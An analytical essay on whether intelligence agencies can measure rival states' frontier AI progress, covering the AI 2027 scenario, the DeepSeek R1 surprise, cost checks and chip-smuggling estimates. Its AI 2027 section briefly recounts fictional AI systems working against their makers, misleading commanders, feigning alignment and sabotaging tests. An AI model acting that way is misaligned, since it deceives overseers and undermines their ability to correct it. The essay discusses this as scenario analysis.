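# What intelligence agencies know about rival nations' frontier AI progress

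## What takeover scenarios assume states know

For most of the twentieth century, intelligence agencies' hardest technical targets were weapons, including bombers, missiles, and nuclear and biological programmes. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence also became a hard target. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Officials in both countries treat the gap between American and Chinese models as a matter of national security, but it is unclear whether either government can measure it.

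In several widely read forecasts of how AI systems might slip out of human control, a government has to decide whether to pause its own work, sabotage a rival's, or race. Its choice depends on what it believes about the rival. A six-month pause gives away the lead if the rival is two months behind, but matters little if the rival is two years behind. JD Vance, the US vice-president, raised much the same problem in an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, which criticizes such forecasts. When asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

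A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) defines as "the learned numerical parameters that encode a model's capabilities". Whoever has the file can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and test these open-weight models. Others only let outsiders use a model over the internet. Developers also have unreleased models, which they test or use internally. Compute means the chips used to train and run a model, or the computing work those chips do. The capability lag between two countries is the time between the leader first reaching a level of ability and the rival reaching it.

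An agency has roughly four ways to learn about a rival's AI progress. It can recruit agents with access, intercept communications, and buy or take imagery, mostly from satellites. It can also read public sources, which for AI include research papers, company accounts, trade data and the released models themselves. A satellite can photograph a datacentre and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing. Anyone can test a released model, but the developer decides when to release it. To learn about a model that a rival is keeping to itself, an agency has to rely mainly on agents and intercepts.

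### Six months behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed of the takeover scenarios. It follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, from mid-2025 until AI systems either exterminate humanity or, in a second ending, stay under the control of a small committee. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and each speeds up the research that produces the next, so a lead of a few months comes to look decisive. The group presents the scenario as a forecast with wide error bars. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

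By mid-2026 in AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent trails the best OpenBrain models by about six months. The narrator states the six-month lag without qualification, but a footnote gives some idea of where such a number comes from. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which startled Washington. R1 was competitive with o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, so the release dates alone would give a lag of one month. AI 2027 suggests the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and so presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

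A government analyst would have to reason in much the same way. Only the release dates and test scores are observed. The rest is a guess about an unreleased model, and it accounts only for the time OpenAI had its model before releasing it. DeepSeek must also have had R1 in some form before publishing it, so an estimate of the lag between the two companies' best internal models has to subtract that interval. US officials can ask OpenAI when its model first worked, but they cannot ask DeepSeek.

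The scenario depends on China's lag behind the internal American frontier, not the public one. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by a co-author of the scenario, puts that lag at about six months until early 2027, when the internal frontier is already pulling away from anything the public can see.

### A theft noticed in a morning

AI 2027 describes Chinese intelligence stealing the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased OpenBrain model, in February 2027. A monitoring agent, itself a copy of Agent-1, detects an anomalous data transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable", so identifying the thief takes no weeks of forensic work and causes no dispute. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation.

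In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, news of the model's theft comes from the victim, not from an agent in Beijing or an intercept. The alarm comes too late to help, because the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The thieves also either fool the live monitoring or switch it off, so it is a little unclear why a monitor raises the alarm at all.

Dean's supplement is more cautious than the story, and has the US government finding out within a month. It draws on a poll of ten people at an online security session in January 2025, who put the chance of discovery in under a month at 46.9%. Dean raised this slightly, reasoning that government scrutiny would have grown by 2027. The evidence behind the scene is therefore a small poll that rated discovery slightly less likely than not, even with a month allowed. Participants in a discussion of AI and cyber risk that the Federation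 of American Scientists wrote up in January 2026 were less optimistic about detection. They thought many laboratories still run security closer to that of a university or a start-up, and they listed "undetected compromise" among the dangers.

The assumption of quick detection also shapes what the thieves do. In 2026 China's planners think they can steal the weights perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They therefore agonise over whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. If they expected to go unnoticed, they would have much less reason to wait or to stop at one theft.

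By May 2027 the American side is even more confident. OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections out of its datacentres, so copying Agent-3, a file of around ten terabytes, would now take more than three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would not guarantee safety against a top-priority operation with a billion dollars and a thousand specialists. Their strongest claim for American intelligence is in a footnote, where they write that, with inspections of the datacentres and an espionage network on high alert, the US agencies are "confident that they would at least know in advance" if China were preparing such an attempt.

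The confidence sits oddly with the rest of the chapter. In the same month one spy is still passing OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets to Beijing, and the Americans catch that person only in August, after they start wiretapping employees. Nor does the espionage network look well placed. Dean estimates how many employees with access to the most valuable recent secrets are leaking to the other side:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
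|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sources inside OpenBrain | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| American sources inside DeepCent | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are guesses. Dean starts from a rate of about 0.5% of key staff, roughly that of spies on the Manhattan Project, and adjusts it using another question from the poll of ten, who gave a 51% chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in an American government project and 32% for a Chinese one. The table also leaves out sources elsewhere, such as an American agent in a Chinese ministry or security service, who would be likelier than a DeepCent engineer to hear of a planned theft. Still, in Dean's estimates the United States loses its last source inside DeepCent in May 2027, the month of the confident footnote, and has none there afterward.

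### Two months behind

The stolen weights shorten the lag. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI systems give it a research speed-up of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. This figure, which the authors call the progress multiplier, is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the pace without it. At 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half unaided. The multiplier excludes gains from more compute, which the authors take to be about half of all AI progress.

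The lag and the speed-ups are closely related. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain has a speed-up of 10 in June and DeepCent has the same speed-up in August, which is one way to arrive at the two-month lag. To check that figure, someone in Washington would therefore have to know how much DeepCent's best internal model was helping its researchers, and testing a released model would not reveal that. Even a short lag can represent a lot of research, because at a speed-up of 25, a month of OpenBrain's work equals about two years of unaided research on algorithms.

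In the August section of AI 2027, the narrator states the figure in a passage about Beijing, without saying which characters know it. Before China lost its last spy, it had learned about Agent-3's capabilities and design and the plans for Agent-4. Chinese leaders can therefore work out where they stand by comparing their own model with the stolen description. AI 2027 doesn't mention Washington having a similar description of DeepCent's work.

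By September the Americans have a figure for China's lag anyway. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The team wants to shelve the model, but the company's leaders hesitate, partly because DeepCent is "just two months behind". In October the less worried researchers and executives give the same figure to the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company and government representatives that must decide whether to stop using the model. They argue that a slowdown would sacrifice the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

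AI 2027 does not explain how the figure got from the narrator to the committee. In the scenario, over half of China's compute sits in a single guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where DeepCent has cut its outside connections and compartmentalized its staff. Intercepts or a source elsewhere in the Chinese state could still have supplied an estimate, but analysts would have given it as a range with a confidence level. The committee hears a single number that has not changed for three months.

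The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain steps back in October, and by December it and DeepCent run models of similar ability, which is roughly what one would expect if the lag really had been two months. In the other ending, DeepCent falls three months behind by November, and the president is told that America is winning. Neither ending depends on a wrong estimate of the lag, so the reader never sees how such an error would affect the vote.

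### Where the characters are in the dark

Kokotajlo and colleagues do depict ignorance in AI 2027, much of it among America's allies. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it then defined deployment as external release, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. The US government waits until August to give its closest intelligence partners useful information and limited access. In October, other allied governments find out that the Americans have been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models.

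This weakens the premise. In the scenario, Britain cannot tell what a company in San Francisco has in its datacentres, even though it has one of the world's better signals-intelligence agencies and has worked closely with the American ones for decades. Yet Washington knows the gap with DeepCent to the month, despite looking at a closed country and a sealed site. Britain surely does not spy on its ally as hard as America spies on China, but the scenario still needs American collection against DeepCent to be extraordinarily good, and its table of sources gives little sign of that.

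Even in the American government, only about fifty officials know the full capabilities of OpenBrain's Agent-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues place them in the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the AI Safety Institute and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The ten from Defense might include someone from the National Security Agency, which is part of that department, but the list doesn't include the CIA. An analyst outside this group could know everything about DeepCent and still misjudge how far it lags behind OpenBrain, without knowing what OpenBrain had.

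After the theft of Agent-2, American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage, because DeepCent has already moved 40% of China's AI compute into the guarded zone and disconnected it. Dean estimates that the attacks slow DeepCent by 3% in April 2027 and 10% in August, reaching 40% only in December, when American models are far better at hacking. Disconnection should hinder spying as well as sabotage, so if the attackers could not get in to do damage in spring, it is hard to see how they got in to read the test results.

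Later, leaders start to rely on AI systems for information about the rival. In the race ending, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about America in Beijing. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats suspect that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to share its makers' goals, and they offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China thinks this is a trick and refuses. The Americans then propose tests that China can run itself. The tests find nothing wrong, the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged them, and the talks make no progress. By this stage, each government knows roughly how strong the other's model is but cannot establish what its goals are.

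### What critics have made of it

The published replies to *AI 2027* contain little about what states know of their rivals' AI progress. Most are about how fast AI research can speed up, or whether AI development should be framed as a race with China.

*AI 2027*, a review in Inference Magazine, comes closest. It doubts both that small leads would grow so large and that they would bring decisive power. The reviewer finds the story's jubilant officials unbelievable, because great powers fear any upset to the nuclear balance and each would want, as far as possible, to verify the other's capabilities and have its own verified. On that view, governments would have to bargain for knowledge of their rivals, whereas the October committee simply has it. The reviewer also notes that the mere perception of a decisive advantage could threaten a country, which makes a wrong estimate dangerous in itself,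 but does not discuss how a state would form a correct one.

Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, comes close to stating the premise in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that if America is on course to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) three months before China, and everybody realises this ahead of time, China may consider doing "something dramatic", such as striking American datacentres, or the two may make a deal. He does not explore the condition that everybody realises this, but the outcome depends on it. China would have no motive to strike if it thought it was a month ahead, and it might strike on a rumour if it could not tell who was ahead.

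*AI 2027 Response* takes the gap as given and argues that even a few months' difference could create massive differences in power, especially if AI is improving quickly. If that is right, agencies need their most accurate estimates when a rival's AI is improving fastest. Bayesian Investor's *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025) expects it to take about three years to get from AI that outperforms every human coder to superintelligence, compared with about one year in the AI 2027 scenario. Three years would give agencies time to correct a mistake. The post also sees a lot of uncertainty in how governments would react.

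*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains, while making a different point, that the scenario explains the Chinese company, DeepCent, in much less detail than the American one, OpenBrain. Readers learn how OpenBrain is organised but little about how DeepCent works. An American analyst would be in roughly the same position, yet the scenario's characters never seem hampered by it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and would add a couple of strange, consequential events for realism. A badly wrong intelligence estimate could be one of them. Many Chinese media reports on the scenario left out DeepCent and the race with America altogether, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which looked mainly at the first few days after publication.

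Other work shares this premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an earlier manuscript that Lawfare summarised, holds that reaching superintelligence first would give America or China a decisive economic and military advantage, so it matters greatly who is ahead. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set out two scenarios for 2028 that depend on the size of the American lead, and argues that the right policies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Somebody would have to measure that lead to know whether the policies had worked. MAIM, a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, assumes that they would see such a bid coming.

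### Five claims

The claim "States know how far behind the rival is" is too vague to test. It combines five narrower claims, and some could be true of a given government while others are false.

1. States can count a rival's compute. *AI 2027* gives China 12% of the world total in mid-2026 and 10% a year later, and its diplomats reason that major datacentres are hard to miss. But buildings are easier to see than chips. By the authors' figures China doubles its stock in the year to mid-2026, and smuggled chips supply about 30% of the increase. A count that misses those is badly off.

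2. States can rank a rival's released models. The comparison of R1 with o1 is of this kind. Anyone can run the tests, so the claim fails only if competent testers, working on the same models, come out with very different lags.

3. States can judge a rival's unreleased models. The October committee relies on this one, and so does the comparison of 10 with 25. Good evidence for it would be a government that had described a rival's model correctly before the release.

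4. States can notice the theft of a model and tell who did it. The story allows a morning, the authors' supplement a month. The May footnote goes further, to foreknowledge of a theft that has not yet begun.

5. States can do all this in time. An estimate has to reach the people deciding while it is still true, and with enough confidence behind it for them to act. In the scenario DeepCent goes from six months behind to two in little over a year, so a careful report that took a quarter to produce could describe a gap that no longer existed.

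## How DeepSeek's models surprised Washington

Washington's alarm over DeepSeek's R1 is the best public evidence of how closely the US government was following a Chinese developer. DeepSeek should have been easy to follow, because it published its weights and methods, and its founder had explained his plans to a journalist.

### What anyone could read before 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using AI and that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. In May 2023 High-Flyer moved its work on large AI models into a new company, DeepSeek, and announced that it was aiming for human-level AI. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) interviewed Liang that month in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, for the Chinese outlet Waves. Yu described two supercomputers, one with 1,100 AI chips and a newer one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and cited a count of no more than five companies in China with over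 10,000 such chips. Liang said the company would do research rather than build applications, that High-Flyer had the budget for it, and that it could publish most of its results.

An analyst could reasonably have dismissed this as a fund trying to look clever, and Yu asked Liang whether the talk of AI was just a way of attracting attention. The company became harder to dismiss in May 2024, when it released an open-weight model called V2. V2 cost about one yuan to run per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response.

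Yu interviewed Liang again that July, and ChinaTalk published an annotated English translation, *Deepseek*, late in 2024. Yu listed Americans who admired V2, including the chief analyst at the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, who thought the model's technical paper might be the best of the year. Liang said that Americans produced innovations like V2 every day and were surprised because a Chinese company had joined in. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, and had never been money.

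ChinaTalk introduced the translation by calling DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". By then the company had released a preview of R1, and ChinaTalk reported that the preview beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. ChinaTalk also repeated an outside analyst's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation after the A100. The company admitted only to having 10,000 A100s. So the main elements of the January surprise were available for free in English some weeks earlier.

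Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant writing in Institutional Investor, counted more than ten DeepSeek papers before the one on R1, as well as posts on X and YouTube from October 2023. A Bloomberg columnist wrote in mid-2024 that a DeepSeek coding model had impressed much of the global tech community and cost a fraction of what American models did.

The government also had its own reason to expect strong Chinese models. Its export controls of October 2022 banned Nvidia's best chips from China, but Nvidia quickly produced versions that were nearly as good and stayed just within the rules. Former officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the mistake was clear inside the government by December 2022. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the government did not close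 the loophole until October 2023, and Chinese companies legally bought enormous numbers of the chips in the intervening year.

### V3, R1 and the fall in the markets

DeepSeek released its next large model, V3, on 26 December 2024, with open weights and a detailed technical report. It soon ranked in the top ten on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that V3 might change how much it costs to train models, but share prices barely moved.

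R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the United States. That day Nvidia lost nearly 17% of its market value, or more than $600 billion. CSIS described this as the most visible part of a wider fall in American technology shares. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, noted that prices recovered some of the loss within the week.

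Investors were reacting largely to V3, which had come out a month earlier. S&P Global describes V3's effect as "delayed but market-altering", because R1 and the popular app drew attention to how cheaply DeepSeek had trained V3. The training cost that frightened investors, under $6 million, had been public since Christmas.

The US government responded publicly about a day after the markets did. On 28 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was looking into the security implications and that Trump saw a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Late that evening the Pentagon's network agency moved to block DeepSeek's website, after Defense Department staff had been connecting their work computers to the company's servers in China for at least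 two days.

That week, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. He told reporters that somebody had suggested to him that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). The model's weights had been online for over a week, so people could test at least its abilities without taking China's word.

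### Checking the $5.6 million

The cost of DeepSeek's models was harder to verify than their abilities, but an analyst could have learned a good deal about it from public sources. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The check compares the work needed to train such a model with the work those chips could have done. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which is another word for weights, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

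6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The reported chip-hours come to about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by this figure gives an average of 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. According to the research institute Epoch AI, an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. DeepSeek would therefore have run its chips at about a third of their peak speed.

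That share of peak performance is high but believable. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% of peak when it estimates what Chinese companies spend on this kind of training. DeepSeek also did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the figure at around 23% of the higher 8-bit peak. If the result had been 90%, the analyst would have known that DeepSeek had used more chips, or more hours, than it admitted.

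The check has two weaknesses. Anyone can count the active parameters in the published weights, but the token count comes from DeepSeek. A company could halve both the tokens and the hours in its report and still pass. The check also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. An H800 computes as fast as the banned H100 and differs in how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, so the result is the same for either.

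Some sceptics thought V3 was too good to have been trained with as little computing as DeepSeek claimed. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much computing and performed noticeably worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, which DeepSeek had described in print. On balance, DeepSeek seems to have reported its computing hours honestly, and an analyst could have concluded this with moderate confidence in the first week of January.

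People misunderstood the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek had said covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. Before R1 came out, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explained the omission at length in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. After the market fell, others attempted a fuller account, including SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek Debates* and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek later published a separate figure for R1, which ITPro reported in *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*.

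| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | The further training that produced R1 | DeepSeek, reported by ITPro |
| $5.6 million | The official training of V3 | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each |
| $11–22 million | Experiments leading up to V3 | Interconnects' estimate of 2–4 times V3's compute, at the same price |
| About $500 million | One year of running DeepSeek | Interconnects |
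| Near $1 billion | Chips and earlier research | CSET |
| $1.6 billion | Servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | SemiAnalysis, reported by CSIS |

The lower rows are rough, and the last two depend on how many chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders could only guess. But the range matters more than any single row. Lambert estimated that the leading American companies spent around $10 billion a year on AI models. Compared with that, DeepSeek looks about twenty times cheaper to run if the right figure is $500 million, which is still impressive, and nearly two thousand times cheaper if it is $5.6 million. An investor who believed the lower figure had good reason to sell Nvidia.

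The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* gave Congress a partial correction to DeepSeek's cost figure. It relayed the objection that the figure covered only renting chips, and that buying them would cost tens of millions of dollars. That estimate is about right for the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used to train V3, which would cost $61 million at $30,000 each, but it is far too low for all the chips the company is thought to have owned.

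### Who was surprised

The most direct public statement about the agencies comes from Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence. In a podcast with her colleague Elizabeth Economy, she said that DeepSeek had surprised markets and investors, and that "it was a surprise to the CIA" (Economy and Zegart, 2025). She did not say how she knew this about the CIA. At a meeting of Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the news broke, she had found that DeepSeek surprised none of the AI faculty, who had been following it for a couple of years. Economy agreed that the government had been surprised and recalled a similar meeting in California, where DeepSeek had unsettled the China specialists but not the people from AI companies.

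OpenAI, at least, was less calm. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team met senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, and told them that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek appeared five months later.

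So some senior officials had a correct numerical estimate of the lead, but OpenAI had wrongly expected the runner-up to be another American laboratory. Mulligan's job gives her a reason to stress how close China is, but her story doesn't flatter her employer, and it fits what others noticed. CSIS argues that V3 and R1 continued existing trends in performance and cost, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had produced them. Liang had said much the same about V2 in July.

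It also explains how Stanford's faculty and OpenAI could react so differently. The professors knew that DeepSeek had a strong team that published good work, and OpenAI may well have known that too. But none of the accounts shows that anybody went further and predicted that this team would be the first in the world to reproduce a particular unpublished method.

Military personnel at the Pentagon began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code in the autumn of 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025). Security teams raised no concern because the code's connection to China wasn't clear to them. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, describes staff using the chatbot that autumn and treats this as a sign that some national security practitioners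 already knew what DeepSeek could do. But the autumn activity was the code downloads, and staff used the chatbot the following January.

The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's models surprised them. Their statements are weak evidence that nobody warned them, since an official who ignored a warning has good reason to deny receiving one.

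### Collection, analysis or attention

What the agencies knew about DeepSeek before January 2025 is classified. They may have lacked the information (a failure of collection) or had it and misjudged it (a failure of analysis). The failure may also have been one of attention, if the agencies never looked hard at the company or their leaders did not read their reports. These explanations are hard to separate from outside because each would have left officials equally startled.

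The claim that agencies failed to collect enough intelligence on DeepSeek rests mainly on inference. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. In The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*, he made clear that he was going by the reactions of markets and policymakers and had no access to the intelligence reporting. His guess is plausible because most collection still went to traditional threats. But a lack of secret information seems unlikely to explain the surprise, since V3 and a preview of R1 were already public, though an agent in DeepSeek's office could have supplied R1's release date and a true count of the company's chips.

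A failure of analysis is a more likely explanation for the surprise. To see that V3 mattered, someone had to compare it with the best American models, including those not yet released. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Zegart argued in Fox News that the agencies are badly placed to do this. The agencies focus on foreign countries, they wrote, and have never built a robust way to judge how American technology compares. Innovation used to happen inside government, where officials could see it, but now happens in companies. An intelligence analyst who wants to call an American AI company must first get through bureaucratic hurdles, because the agencies treat such calls as intelligence collection. Officials who could not make the comparison themselves had to rely on briefings like OpenAI's.

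Analysts may also have started with the wrong picture of China. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in the same set of interviews for The Cipher Brief that many people in American national security still saw it as a "smash-and-grab" operation that steals what others invent. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes the conventional wisdom that America had a decisive advantage, partly because its companies could afford far more computing power. To someone who held both beliefs, a Chinese paper reporting excellent results on modest hardware would look like an exaggeration.

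They had a warning about such beliefs in August 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro smartphone. Usher pointed out that the phone's performance shocked mostly the same people.

The public record best fits the explanation that Washington failed to pay attention. Everything in the first part of this story came from newspapers, newsletters and technical papers, and Yu counted only seven start-ups in China building large models, so DeepSeek was not hard to find. After the surprise, a single research assistant working for Zegart collected the names of all 223 contributors to five DeepSeek papers and, using AI tools to search the internet, found detailed records for 201 of them. More than half had never trained outside China. The work required no security clearance, and much of it would have been possible a few months earlier.

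The case that agencies missed the signs looks stronger in hindsight than it was. The Cipher Brief lists among those signs DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre office and the subsidies for computing power in its home city of Hangzhou. But an analyst who flagged every Chinese start-up with a big office and local subsidies would raise so many false alarms that readers would stop paying attention. The V2 price war and the R1 preview are better evidence. Even so, outsiders can't rule out that an agency noted both and filed a sound report that was ignored in the last weeks of an outgoing administration.

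There is also a reasonable argument that the agencies did not fail. DeepSeek's results were on trend. The figure that sank Nvidia's shares was accurate and came with a caveat that investors overlooked, and no agency is responsible for forecasting share prices. On this view, politicians became alarmed because the markets did, and the markets had misread a technical report. This explains the timing well, since V3 caused no stir in Washington until shares fell. It fits less well with Mulligan's account, in which the laboratory's nationality jarred the government. Officials who believed that China was far behind were wrong about something agencies are supposed to tell them, regardless of the investors' mistake.

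Zegart and Rice called DeepSeek a "near-miss", a surprise unlikely to give China a lasting advantage. Washington's lateness did little harm because DeepSeek gave its model away, and American laboratories could read the paper and copy the methods within weeks. If DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself, Washington could not have tested the model or checked the chip-hour figures.

### Kimi K3

Washington had a similar surprise in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. According to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind only those companies' newest models. Within days Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, published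 a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap was now roughly a matter of weeks.

In January 2025, people were astonished that a Chinese laboratory could build such a capable model, and at so little cost. By 2026, the surprise was different because people already accepted both points. K3 was cheaper than its American rivals but more expensive than other Chinese models, and Moonshot was well known because Kimi K2 had attracted major interest from developers a year earlier. Observers had also gone from vaguely believing that America had a decisive lead to estimating that lead in months, and a new model could contradict such an estimate.

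They found out in much the same way as before. If Fedasiuk is right, the gap had been shrinking while Moonshot was still training K3, and the estimate of six to eight months was already out of date while people were repeating it. His own figure compares K3 with the American models on sale, so it leaves out any that their makers were still testing in private.

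## Counting a rival's chips and tracing where a model was trained

About a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official named the chips the company had probably trained it on and the country where it had used them. In February 2026, an anonymous senior official had made a similar claim about a DeepSeek model two months before its release. If both claims were right, American intelligence on Chinese hardware is much better than the surprise over R1 suggests. Outsiders can check part of this by counting the chips China owns or rents and by tracing individual models to the hardware used to train them.

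### Chips bought and chips made at home

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents rather than individually. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, so it overstates how well some hardware performs.

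The count starts with sales. Nvidia reports its revenue, and its largest customers report what they spend on equipment. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses both, along with analysts' estimates, to estimate who owns the chips. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that each of the top American cloud companies owned more than all of them combined.

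The 5% includes chips from Huawei, China's main producer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, so analysts can use its memory supply to cap the estimate without seeing inside a factory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

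Other methods give China a larger share. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled public data on more than 500 machines and found about 15% of their combined performance in China and 75% in the United States. It could include only machines that left some public trace, and it sorted them by location, which does not show who uses them.

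Counting smuggled chips helps reconcile the lower figures. Epoch AI's ownership estimate is a little over a million H100-equivalents, about the same as its separate estimate for the chips China bought legally or made itself. Adding its median estimate for smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total to between 8% and 9%, and the full range of its smuggling estimate gives 7% to 13%. The 12% that *AI 2027* assumed for mid-2026 was at least close, since it falls near the top of that range.

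### Smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which examines both ends of the trade. On the export side, it compiles public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips left the legal supply chain. The allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total.

In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 or so went to China, and the model allows for the possibility that none did.

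The analysts then have to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, they use a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. This guess affects the answer more than any of the documents. If every alleged chip had really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would mean a total of 375,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would mean three million.

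On the Chinese side, the model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and in 2024 American reporters found between 70 and 100 of them. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model allows for about 200 to 12,000 chips in a normal year.

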